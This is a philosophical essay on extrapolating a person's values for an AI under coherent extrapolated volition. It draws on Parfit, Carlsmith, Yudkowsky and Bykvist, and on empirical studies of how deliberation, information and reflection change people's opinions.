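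Steuwer's *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (2020) describes the relation Parfit cared about as a combination of connectedness and continuity "with any cause". On that view, it makes no difference whether a new belief comes from a book or from an AI that edits a mind directly.

A rival view is that people are living organisms and survive as long as the organism does, whatever happens to their memories and values. On this view, a person who learned new facts or thought for fifty years would still be the same person, though she could come to hold opinions she would now disown.

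### Facts, years and a mind the size of a galaxy

Small additions of knowledge hardly weaken the links. After Fred learns about box B, he has the same past, plans and temperament. Larger changes of desire need not end a life either. Parfit imagines two people merging into one. One hates red hair and always votes Labour, and the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, so the resulting person is a floating voter with no feelings about red hair. Parfit argues that only "the very self-satisfied" would regard such a change in their characteristics and desires as death, since many people welcome treatments that have this effect.

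Fifty years of thinking would break more of the direct links between a person and her present self. Suppose a woman keeps 97 percent of her remaining links each year. After fifty years she would have 0.97⁵⁰ of them, or about 22 percent, and after five hundred years almost none, although each year would still be linked to the next. Parfit suspected that direct links (connectedness) matter more than an unbroken chain of them (continuity). He imagined beings who reproduce by splitting in two, and said that one of them would be as distant from a remote successor as he was from his great-great-grandson. *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on his paper, also lists immortal bodies with shifting personalities. A very long deliberation might produce something similar.

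In *The importance of self-identity* (1971), Parfit suggests that people may be justified in not identifying with their past or future selves if the links to those selves are weak enough. A woman who feels no stake in what she would think after five hundred years is therefore not necessarily shortsighted.

Learning new facts and thinking for years also affect different links. The altruist who reads the egoist novel in an afternoon keeps nearly all her memories and habits but loses the one concern that the AI's question was about. If she spent fifty years thinking about altruism instead, she might forget her school friends and acquire new habits, yet still care about strangers for the same reasons as now. The new egoist has many more links to the original woman, but the aged altruist seems better placed to speak for her about helping strangers. Counting links is therefore the wrong way for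 an AI to limit extrapolation, since it would have to identify which links bear on the question.

Carlsmith imagines a galaxy-sized version of himself that wants a world of tiny mirrors. Its psychological links to him are strained in two ways. It could remember every day of his life better than he does, but even if all his memories survived, they would be a tiny fraction of its own. It also uses concepts he can't represent and wants things he can't understand. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith allows that this being might not be him, but doubts that this matters to the view that his idealized attitudes determine what is valuable for him. Some form of psychological continuity might be enough for that view, and he worries more about whether to trust the being.

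### What could give the verdict authority

One possible answer is that a verdict has authority over a person only if it is her own, so the extrapolated being must be numerically identical to her. But the brainwashed prisoner shows that identity isn't enough, and Wiggins's case suggests that it isn't necessary. The parliament that Muehlhauser and Williamson propose would contain many distinct extrapolated versions of one person, at most one of which could be identical to her. Requiring identity would mean giving that version all the votes, which would be strange.

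Continuity is a better candidate, because it comes in degrees and would let authority fade gradually. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes and criticizes an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that shows both the appeal and the limits of continuity. A young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates and intends to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking is his "corrupted later self". In middle age he asks for her consent, and she refuses, which Parfit approves of.

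Beck answers that a man who loses his socialism still has many of his memories, traits and projects, and that his wife made her promise to the whole man. The older man therefore keeps some right to release her from it. Beck also points out that if the younger and older man are two selves, the younger one had no right to give away the older one's land.

This last objection creates a difficulty for extrapolation, because the links between two selves are equally strong in both directions. If they are too weak for the young man to bind the old one, they are also too weak for the reverse. Even strong links don't show which self should give way when the two disagree. An AI that acted on a fifty-year extrapolation would be siding with the later self, and continuity alone gives it no reason to do so.

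Endorsement gives a reason to side with one self over another. On this view, the extrapolated person speaks for the original if the original accepts her as a spokeswoman, perhaps by accepting the changes that would produce her. This fits the young Russian, who rejects his future self, and someone who asks a friend to decide for her, even though the friend is a different person. It also addresses Connie Rosati's worry that an advisor may be alien to the person it advises, since the person could refuse such an advisor. But a person might approve of each change and still reject the self that the changes eventually produce.

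### Approving each step and approving the result

On the earlier scale, −100 is a complete egoist and 100 a complete altruist. Suppose a woman is at 40, and at every stage she would approve of becoming any self within 10 points of her current position. She approves of moving to 30, then from 30 to 20, and after ten such steps she is at −60. The woman at 40 would be appalled by the one at −60. Like memory in the library fine case, approval can hold between each self and the next without holding between the first and the last.

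If the AI counts stepwise approval, it could equally take her up to 100 in six steps. It could lead her anywhere on the scale, so whoever chose the steps would in effect choose her values. If it counts only her direct approval of the result, it can't take her below 30 or above 50, so extrapolation could never correct her values by much.

Requiring direct approval could also block moral progress. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and say yes or no before the AI acted. He imagines Americans in 1800 judging the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He expects even a good future to contain something that will horrify us. He leaves open whether an AI would need a Last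 Judge.

Christiano expected the small approved steps he had suggested to Carlsmith to help mainly with the most obviously broken and urgent things about our situation, such as the risk of extinction. He expected people to still face hard questions afterward about which idealizations are best. Carlsmith agreed that deferring to such a process was reasonable. The example of the woman who drifts to −60 shows why the process's authority would depend on the kind of step.

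Some steps are safe to repeat. A mathematician who accepts every rule of inference in a thousand-line proof should accept the theorem even if it astonishes her, because valid steps preserve truth however many there are. Correcting factual mistakes is similar, provided that the AI can keep out corrupting information. If Fred wants to replace his false beliefs with true ones, he has a reason to accept the result of a thousand corrections. But small departures from a person's present values add up. A person's approval of each step should therefore count when her reason for accepting that kind of step still applies however often the AI repeats it. When a step merely replaces her values with similar ones, the AI should ask the original person whether she accepts the total change.

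This would partly address the case of the Americans of 1800. Some of their disgust at interracial marriage rested on false beliefs about race, which they had reason to want corrected. But someone who was still disgusted after every correction could refuse further extrapolation, and the AI would then have no authority from him to continue. Yudkowsky's notion of distance can include both considerations, since it also covers how firm the steps leading to a wish were.

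### Approval from the extrapolated self

As *On the limits of idealized values* points out, a process that gives someone new values also gives her a reason to endorse it, so the extrapolated self's approval is weak evidence that the process was a good one. Suppose 99 out of 100 sound processes produce a self that approves of them, and 95 out of 100 corrupting processes do too. If we initially think a process is equally likely to be sound or corrupting, approval raises the probability that it was sound from 50 percent to 99/(99 + 95), or about 51 percent, while disapproval lowers it to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 percent. On these figures, an AI should treat the extrapolated self's disapproval as much stronger evidence than its approval.

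### Why extrapolate a person but not a dog

Carlsmith asks what an ant or a rock would value if it had full information. We could build a vast mind out of a dog's, step by step, or pick whichever vast mind most resembled the dog. It seems strange to think that either mind would help an owner decide whether to put the dog down. Carlsmith asks whether humans are different and, if so, why.

A short extrapolation makes sense for Fido. If he is about to lap up antifreeze, his owner can say that Fido wouldn't want it if he knew how ill it would make him, much as we say that Fred wants box B. Extrapolation stops making sense when we ask for Fido's views on moral philosophy. Nothing in him favours one way of acquiring such views over another, so they would come from whoever designed the larger mind.

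People have more to guide the later steps than dogs do, because they think some arguments are better than others and have wishes about which of their desires to keep. If authority comes from endorsement, this makes people more suitable for extrapolation, but only up to a point. Carlsmith's views about good arguments may be no help to him in judging a mind whose concepts he can't represent, and from there on he is in much the same position as Fido.

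Human infants are in that position from the start. Yudkowsky observes that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult; that plan comes only from its genes and its parents. Extrapolating the infant's volition by itself might turn it into a "super-infant" instead of a person, which he compares to following philosophy off a cliff. He would let humanity's extrapolated wishes decide such cases. A six-year-old might then have to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. This seems sensible, but the child's development would then depend on what other people endorse for her.

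Yudkowsky also considers a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his volition from the waving leaves. This wouldn't be extrapolation, even if we called it that, and he thinks Fred would object. Even if the leaves waved in favour, that wouldn't be evidence of what Fred wants. For the same reason, Yudkowsky insists that extrapolation build up from the present person, using standards the person already has. An AI therefore couldn't simply pick the vast mind that most resembled that person.

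A climb can still go a very long way, and Yudkowsky's rule that distance should weaken commands faster than warnings would then apply. But the rule runs into difficulty with the galaxy-sized self, which commands the world of mirrors and warns against the world of puppies. If that self could forbid things but not command them, Carlsmith might end up with neither world.

Yudkowsky also says he could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but would want a comprehensible reason. A patient can have such a reason to trust a surgeon whose methods she doesn't understand, because she can find out how earlier patients did. Carlsmith has no comparable record for the galaxy-sized self. His reason would have to be that this self arose by steps he accepts, and he would need some way to know that without following every step.

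### When each life would bring its own preferences

A person's possible future selves can also disagree even if neither is wiser. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. Whichever life he chooses, he will come to prefer it. Bykvist also describes someone considering marriage who will prefer the other option whichever she chooses. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and think her own falls short, but if she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will wish she had married.

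Better information would settle some of these cases. A man who wants to marry only if he would be glad of it afterwards will change his mind when he learns that he wouldn't be. But people's ideals don't usually apply only for as long as they hold them. Someone who values honesty wants to be honest even in a future where he has stopped caring about it. Two fully informed selves with different ideals may therefore still disagree.

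Bykvist's solution is to let each possible self judge only the life it leads. We compare how much the fiddler favours being a fiddler with how much the philosopher favours being a philosopher, and the more strongly favoured life is better for him. In the earlier motherhood example, the mother rated motherhood at 9 and the childless woman rated childlessness at 8, so motherhood would be slightly better for her. This still requires a common scale. Bykvist suggests measuring how much each self prefers its own life to something it is indifferent to, and comparing those differences.

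Bykvist's rule can conflict with what every version of a person wants. Suppose that if a woman stayed single, she would rate single life at 0 and married life at −2. If she married, she would rate single life at 8 and married life at 6. She would prefer single life in both cases. But on Bykvist's rule, marriage is better for her, because she would favour married life if she led it (6) and be indifferent to single life if she led that (0). An AI that acted on her wishes would keep her single, while one that followed Bykvist's account of her good would have her marry.

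If Bykvist is right, an extrapolated self has little authority over how good the original person's life is for her, because it never leads that life. Even if it despised her ordinary life, that wouldn't make the life bad for her, which answers Sobel's fear that an informed self might think her better off dead. The extrapolated self could still help by predicting how much she would favour each possible life while living it. Choosing by those predictions might mean choosing a life of heroin addiction, since she would be so enthusiastic about heroin as an addict. Bykvist leaves room to exclude such a preference by assuming that the preferences he compares are already rational, autonomous and authentic, so someone has to apply those standards first.

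The rule also covers only a person's own good, whereas CEV includes her wishes about everyone else. She might become either an altruist or an egoist, and these two possible selves might disagree about whether to help a stranger. Letting each judge the life she leads doesn't tell the AI whether to help the stranger.

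## What happens when real people learn more and think longer

Whether a person's better-informed selves would agree is partly an empirical question. Political scientists and psychologists have measured how people's opinions, mostly about candidates, policies and invented dilemmas, change when they learn somewhat more or think somewhat longer. A voter who stops supporting a tax because she learns that it would raise little money has changed her mind about a means. Yudkowsky's larger hopes for the two clauses require people to change their ends as well, and few studies can distinguish the two kinds of change.

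### Estimating what informed voters would want

Many voters rely on cues because they have little time to study policy. Bartels, in *How smart is the American voter?*, gives the example of President Gerald Ford, who once tried to eat a tamale without removing the husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought that a candidate's familiarity with a group's culture was an easy test of whether the candidate could relate to its problems. Bartels says that neither he nor Popkin has any idea whether Mexican American voters would have been right to infer that Ford cared less about their concerns than Ronald Reagan did.

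His own approach was to estimate how the same people would have voted with more knowledge, by giving each of them the views of well-informed people from the same background. Researchers start with a survey that records people's votes, their political knowledge, and facts such as their age, income, religion and union membership. They then fit a model that lets knowledge affect different kinds of people differently. Roughly,

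Chance of voting for a candidate = *F*(background + knowledge + knowledge × background)

Each term has weights estimated from the survey, and *F* turns the total into a probability. The researchers then set everyone's knowledge to the highest level, leave their backgrounds unchanged, and recalculate the probabilities. Political scientists call the results enlightened preferences.

Suppose half of a country's people are workers and half are managers, and that 60 percent of the workers and 50 percent of the managers support a higher minimum wage. Among well-informed people, 70 percent of workers and 40 percent of managers support it. If four fifths of well-informed people are managers, a poll of the well informed would show 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70, or 46 percent support. If each group instead held the views of its well-informed members, overall support would be 55 percent, the same as it is now.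 But the gap between workers and managers would grow from 10 points to 30, so information can drive groups apart without changing the overall result.

Larry Bartels (1996) applied the method to surveys taken after the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a person's actual chance of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed version of that person. These errors partly canceled out among millions of voters, as some political scientists had hoped, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better.

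"Fully informed" here means only as knowledgeable as the people the survey's interviewers rated highest. Such a voter knows far less than Railton's A+. The result also concerns a choice between two candidates, which for most people is a means to other things.

In 1998, Scott Althaus used the same kind of estimate on more than forty policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 election surveys. Informed opinion tended to be more liberal on social issues such as abortion and more conservative about the size of government. Abortion seems closer to a question about ends than a vote for president does, but a person's view of it may also rest on factual beliefs about fetuses, as Yudkowsky's example of Bob shows.

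The main objection is that political knowledge is not randomly assigned. People who follow politics may be more curious or more open to change than others with the same job and income, and those traits could explain their views. Critics tested this by rerunning the method on the five elections from 1992 to 2008, replacing knowledge with the number of adults in a person's household, which should have little to do with voting. The new variable improved the model's fit significantly in three of them.

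The critics also changed people's values in the model instead of their knowledge, using survey measures of egalitarianism and authoritarianism. The margins of error of the two sets of predictions overlapped in nine of twelve cases. Overlapping margins are weak evidence that the predictions are the same, but the result is worrying for anyone who wants to use the method as a small-scale version of "knew more". The model may be assigning people the ends of those who happen to know more about politics, rather than the ends they would have if they learned more themselves.

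Estimated effects of information are often only a quarter to a half as large after adjustment for such differences between people. If that applied to Bartels's ten points, they would shrink to between 2.5 and 5.

### A weekend of deliberation

An experiment avoids some of this problem by giving people information and seeing what they do with it. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, bring them together to discuss the issues with balanced briefing materials, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports a large one called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in groups of about 13 with trained moderators and questioned panels of experts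 who disagreed. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey questions without taking part in the event.

Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarized, because most Republicans and most Democrats were on opposite sides and at least 15 percent of each party had chosen the far end of the scale on their party's side. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 percent before the weekend to 34 percent afterwards. Democratic opposition to the same proposal rose from 58 to 75 percent. Both parties moved in the same direction, but Republicans moved further, so the gap between their average ratings fell from 3.75 points to 2.33.

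The control group hardly changed, so the news that month can't explain these shifts. The largest changes should be read more cautiously. Republicans who had rated the refugee proposal 10 rated it 6.49 on average after the weekend. But someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, so their average would probably have fallen somewhat even if they had stayed at home.

After the weekend of deliberation, the gap between the parties had narrowed significantly on 20 of the 26 polarized proposals. One exception was a Green New Deal, a plan for large public investments in renewable energy and infrastructure. The parties' average ratings of it were 4.59 points apart before the weekend and 4.98 afterwards, though chance could explain the increase. The overall narrowing supports Yudkowsky's expectation that knowing more would increase agreement, at least for Americans who had mostly heard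 one side.

Fishkin and colleagues also attribute the result to people having heard only one side. They think partisans had formed their views without seriously considering the other party's arguments, and moved towards the other party once they did. If so, much of the convergence may come from correcting this imbalance, and there is less reason to expect the same movement from a second or a hundredth weekend, after people have heard both sides.

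Information alone may not have been enough. In earlier deliberative polls that tested information and discussion separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. By contrast, chatbots arguing for one side had large effects, though a balanced briefing isn't meant to persuade people of a particular conclusion. The type of discussion matters too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that like-minded groups become more extreme when they talk, partly because they hear more arguments for what they already believe. The organisers tried to prevent this by mixing the groups, balancing the materials and keeping the final answers confidential.

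It is hard to say whether anyone's ends changed in Dallas. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News (2021) that participants began to see one another as human beings and developed empathy. According to the same report, attitudes shifted as people learned how a proposal would affect others personally. A participant may have come to care more about immigrants, or he may have already cared but not known how much a policy would hurt them. Participants were asked about policies, so their answers can't show which of these happened.

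Republican support for sending aid to reduce poverty and violence in Central America rose from an average of 3.77 to 4.73, but the averages don't show why. A Republican might have become more concerned about Central Americans, or he might have decided that aid would reduce migration, which he already wanted to do. Asking him whether he would still support the aid if it had no effect on migration would have helped to separate the two explanations.

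### What remained ten months later

The control group and participants took further surveys in 2020. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0, most liberal, to 10, most conservative. At the end of the weekend, participants had moved left on four of the five subjects and right on the economy. By July 2020 they had moved much of the way back. Measured against the control group, the effect on policy views seems to have disappeared.

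Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversion doesn't undermine the weekend's results as advice to governments, because the participants gave their judgments while the arguments were fresh, then forgot things and returned to their usual friends and news. This is reasonable if the reversion came from forgetting. But some participants may have thought of good objections at home, or found that what had seemed right among thirteen friendly strangers no longer did. An AI predicting such a person's views would have to decide whether her views on Sunday afternoon or the following July better reflected what she wanted, and the surveys don't show which.

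Participants and the control group differed more in their voting than their policy scores would suggest. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 points in the control group and by 28.2 points among the participants. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to what they call a civic awakening. Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing, and kept learning about politics after the weekend. The effect was strongest among people with moderate or slightly liberal views, especially those without a college degree.

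A difference of 24.4 points is surprisingly large for one weekend a year earlier. Fishkin and colleagues found that differences in who dropped out of each group couldn't explain it. The two groups had also begun with similar attitudes towards people who disagreed with them. Still, people who agree to spend a weekend in Dallas talking about politics may respond to an election campaign differently from others. If the effect is real, it suggests that deliberation can change how someone gathers information even after its direct effect on her opinions has faded. Someone extrapolated for fifty years would keep choosing what to read and whom to listen to.

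### Deliberation with AI

Hosting participants in a hotel for a weekend is expensive, so researchers have begun to use software in place of moderators. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues study whether automated deliberation can also make people vote according to their considered views. In this kind of deliberation, the software only manages turns and keeps the discussion moving, while people supply the arguments.

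In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system in which each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question of British policy. A language model drafts statements that might win the group's support, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterward.

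A preference of 56 to 44 is fairly small, and a group can agree on a statement because it is carefully worded. Two people might both endorse "the state should help parents with childcare costs" when one wants more women to work and the other wants larger families. Their agreement on the policy may be enough for a government, but an AI could not infer from it what either person would want if a policy served only one of those goals.

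Predicting a ranking is a small version of what an AI would have to do under CEV. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues attempted a broader version with 1,052 Americans. They gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person and had it answer a standard social survey as that person would. The model predicted people's answers about 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

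That is good evidence that a model can predict what people think now, but not that it can predict what they would think with more knowledge, since it could do well by learning which opinions usually go together. A deliberative poll would be a better test. A model could read interviews recorded before the weekend and predict each participant's answers after it, and researchers could compare its errors with those from predicting no change. Even a perfect result would only show that the model can predict the effects of four days of deliberation.

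### A few more seconds of thought

Psychologists have usually studied the effects of longer thinking with invented dilemmas. In the best-known type, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. These dilemmas are useful here because the story states the facts. If a participant accepts that killing one person will save five, but changes her answer after more thought, she probably hasn't changed her mind about the consequences. She may be weighing the lives saved differently against the wrong of killing, which is closer to a change in ends.

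According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, people have a quick emotional reaction against harming one person to save five, and need slower, controlled thinking to override it. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested this in two experiments. They gave people either a short or a long fixed time to answer in one, and encouraged them either to respond quickly or to think carefully in the other. People who answered quickly were less likely to sacrifice the one person in the dilemmas that produced the most conflict.

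Later experiments have not consistently found this. One set, with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, used four trolley dilemmas and four decisions about giving money to charity. Some people had to answer under time pressure or while doing another mental task. Neither condition affected moral judgments or generosity. Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues (2024) still describe the findings on moral decisions under time pressure as conflicting.

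Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, tracked whether individual people changed their minds after reflection. Each participant answered a dilemma under time pressure, while a second task took up part of their attention, and then answered it again with no time limit. In four studies, most people who chose to save the greater number on the second attempt had already chosen it on the first, so they mostly hadn't needed reflection to reach that answer.

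Suppose that after thinking, 60 out of 100 people would sacrifice one person to save several, and that 50 of those 60 had said so immediately. A researcher who looked only at the final answers might credit deliberation with all 60, though it could have changed at most 10 of them. An AI extrapolating a person's volition could make the same mistake. If she favours a policy after fifty years of imagined thought, the AI would have to compare that with her initial view to know whether the thinking changed it.

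Even if slow thinking did make people more willing to sacrifice the one, that wouldn't show that they ought to. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against assuming that deliberate reasoning gives the correct answer by definition. People can use such reasoning to find excuses for a first reaction as well as to correct it.

All these experiments compare seconds of thought with, at most, minutes. They are a fair test of the claim that a bit more thought predictably changes moral judgments, and the results give it little support. But we can learn very little from them about Yudkowsky's fifty years, in which a person would read, argue with others and come back to the same question many times.

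### Philosophers who have thought about it for years

Professional philosophers have thought about trolley dilemmas for much longer than an experiment lasts. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested more than 300 of them, along with larger groups of other academics and non-academics. Participants judged pairs of similar cases, and the order varied from person to person. In one pair, one case involved pushing a man in front of a trolley and the other involved diverting a trolley towards a man. People who judge the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly, apparently to stay consistent.

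The order of the questions affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. A philosopher might think the arguments led her to accept or reject this doctrine, even though the order of two questions had just influenced her answer.

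Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in 2015 by making some participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case before answering. The delay didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue did no better.

This is the closest real evidence for the path dependence that worried Carlsmith, and it concerns judgments about cases whose facts are fixed. But these effects, like other survey effects, may wear off by the next day. Still, the two studies show that these philosophers' answers changed with the order of the questions, despite their years of training in moral argument.

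### The ethics of eating meat

In an experiment published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether moral arguments affect everyday choices. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 percent of the students who had studied meat agreed that it is unethical to eat the meat of factory-farmed animals, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charity.

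The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 percent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. The figure fell to 45 percent in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. This is better evidence that moral instruction can change what people do than a survey would be, because the researchers assigned the topics and the receipts don't depend on students' honesty.

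What the students learned is less clear. The argument they read, by the philosopher James Rachels, starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Most students probably accepted that already. If they didn't know how farms treat animals, the new facts would have changed only how they applied a value they already held. If they knew about the farms but had never thought that an animal's pain counted, the teaching changed something closer to what they valued for its own sake. The researchers say they don't know which part of the teaching had the effect. A student might also have bought less meat because her classmates seemed to disapprove of it.

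In a follow-up by the same three researchers, all the students read and discussed Rachels's argument, and half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, with no detectable difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't. This is a small clue that vivid experience of the facts, which Brandt thought so important, added little here to argument and discussion.

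People can also reach a moral conclusion without acting on it. In a 2014 survey of American professors by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, 60 percent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. Yet the ethicists were not detectably less likely than the other professors to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. People who already disliked eating meat may have been more likely to become ethicists, so the survey can't show how studying ethics affected them. But it gives an AI a reason to predict people's wants separately from their moral opinions, since someone may sincerely condemn eating meat and still want to eat it.

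### Whether longer reasoning changes a model's answers

Researchers can make a language model reason for longer or run it a thousand times on the same dilemma, which they can't do with a person. The results are evidence only about models, because a model's moral answers depend heavily on how its developers trained it. Keenan Samway and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 600 trolley problems and compared the models' reasoning before they answered with their explanations afterwards. The reasoning relied more on duties, and the explanations relied more on good consequences.

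That comparison concerns the reasons, not the length of the reasoning. But it matters for an AI that extrapolates someone by having a model write out her deliberation, because the arguments in the text may not be the ones that determined the answer. If the model's answer changed as the text grew longer, researchers would also need to find out whether the person's own answer would change in the same way. For example, a model trained to be more cautious might switch to advising against pushing the man only because a longer text gave it more room to list concerns.

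### Changes over generations

The largest recorded changes in what people value have taken generations. *Value evolution*, an essay written in response to CEV, argues that reflection had little to do with these changes and that societies adopt new values when those values become profitable for the powerful. For example, the northern United States, with its short growing season and its mills, had little use for slaves, so people there could recognize that slavery was monstrous without losing much economically. The essay also claims that cultural change has been speeding up, whereas we would expect it to slow down if people were approaching a settled view.

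Commenters pointed out serious problems with the history. Factories can use labour all year, so a short growing season doesn't explain why the industrial North didn't use slaves. Machines didn't pick most cotton until the middle of the twentieth century, long after abolition. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery were Quakers and evangelicals with religious reasons. The economic account is too simple, but the replies don't show that abolition came from thinking longer. The generations that rejected slavery differed from earlier ones in wealth and religion as well as in what they knew, and there is no control group to separate the effects of these differences.

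One commenter suggested that people in the past often accepted cruel practices only as means to other ends. A Roman visiting the present might be more surprised that we manage without slaves and brutal punishments than horrified by their absence. If he is right, much moral progress came from finding better means to ends that people already had, and progress on prisons could come the same way. Another commenter doubted this, because many people today think criminals deserve to suffer and would oppose gentler prisons even if they reduced crime.

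Researchers could test that disagreement by telling people which facts to assume, as the trolley experiments do. For example, they could say that gentle prisons cut crime by half and ask whether people would still want harsh ones. Those who said no would have wanted harsh prisons only as a means of reducing crime, so better information could bring them into agreement with reformers. The rest would want the punishment for its own sake, and more facts about crime rates would be unlikely to change their minds.
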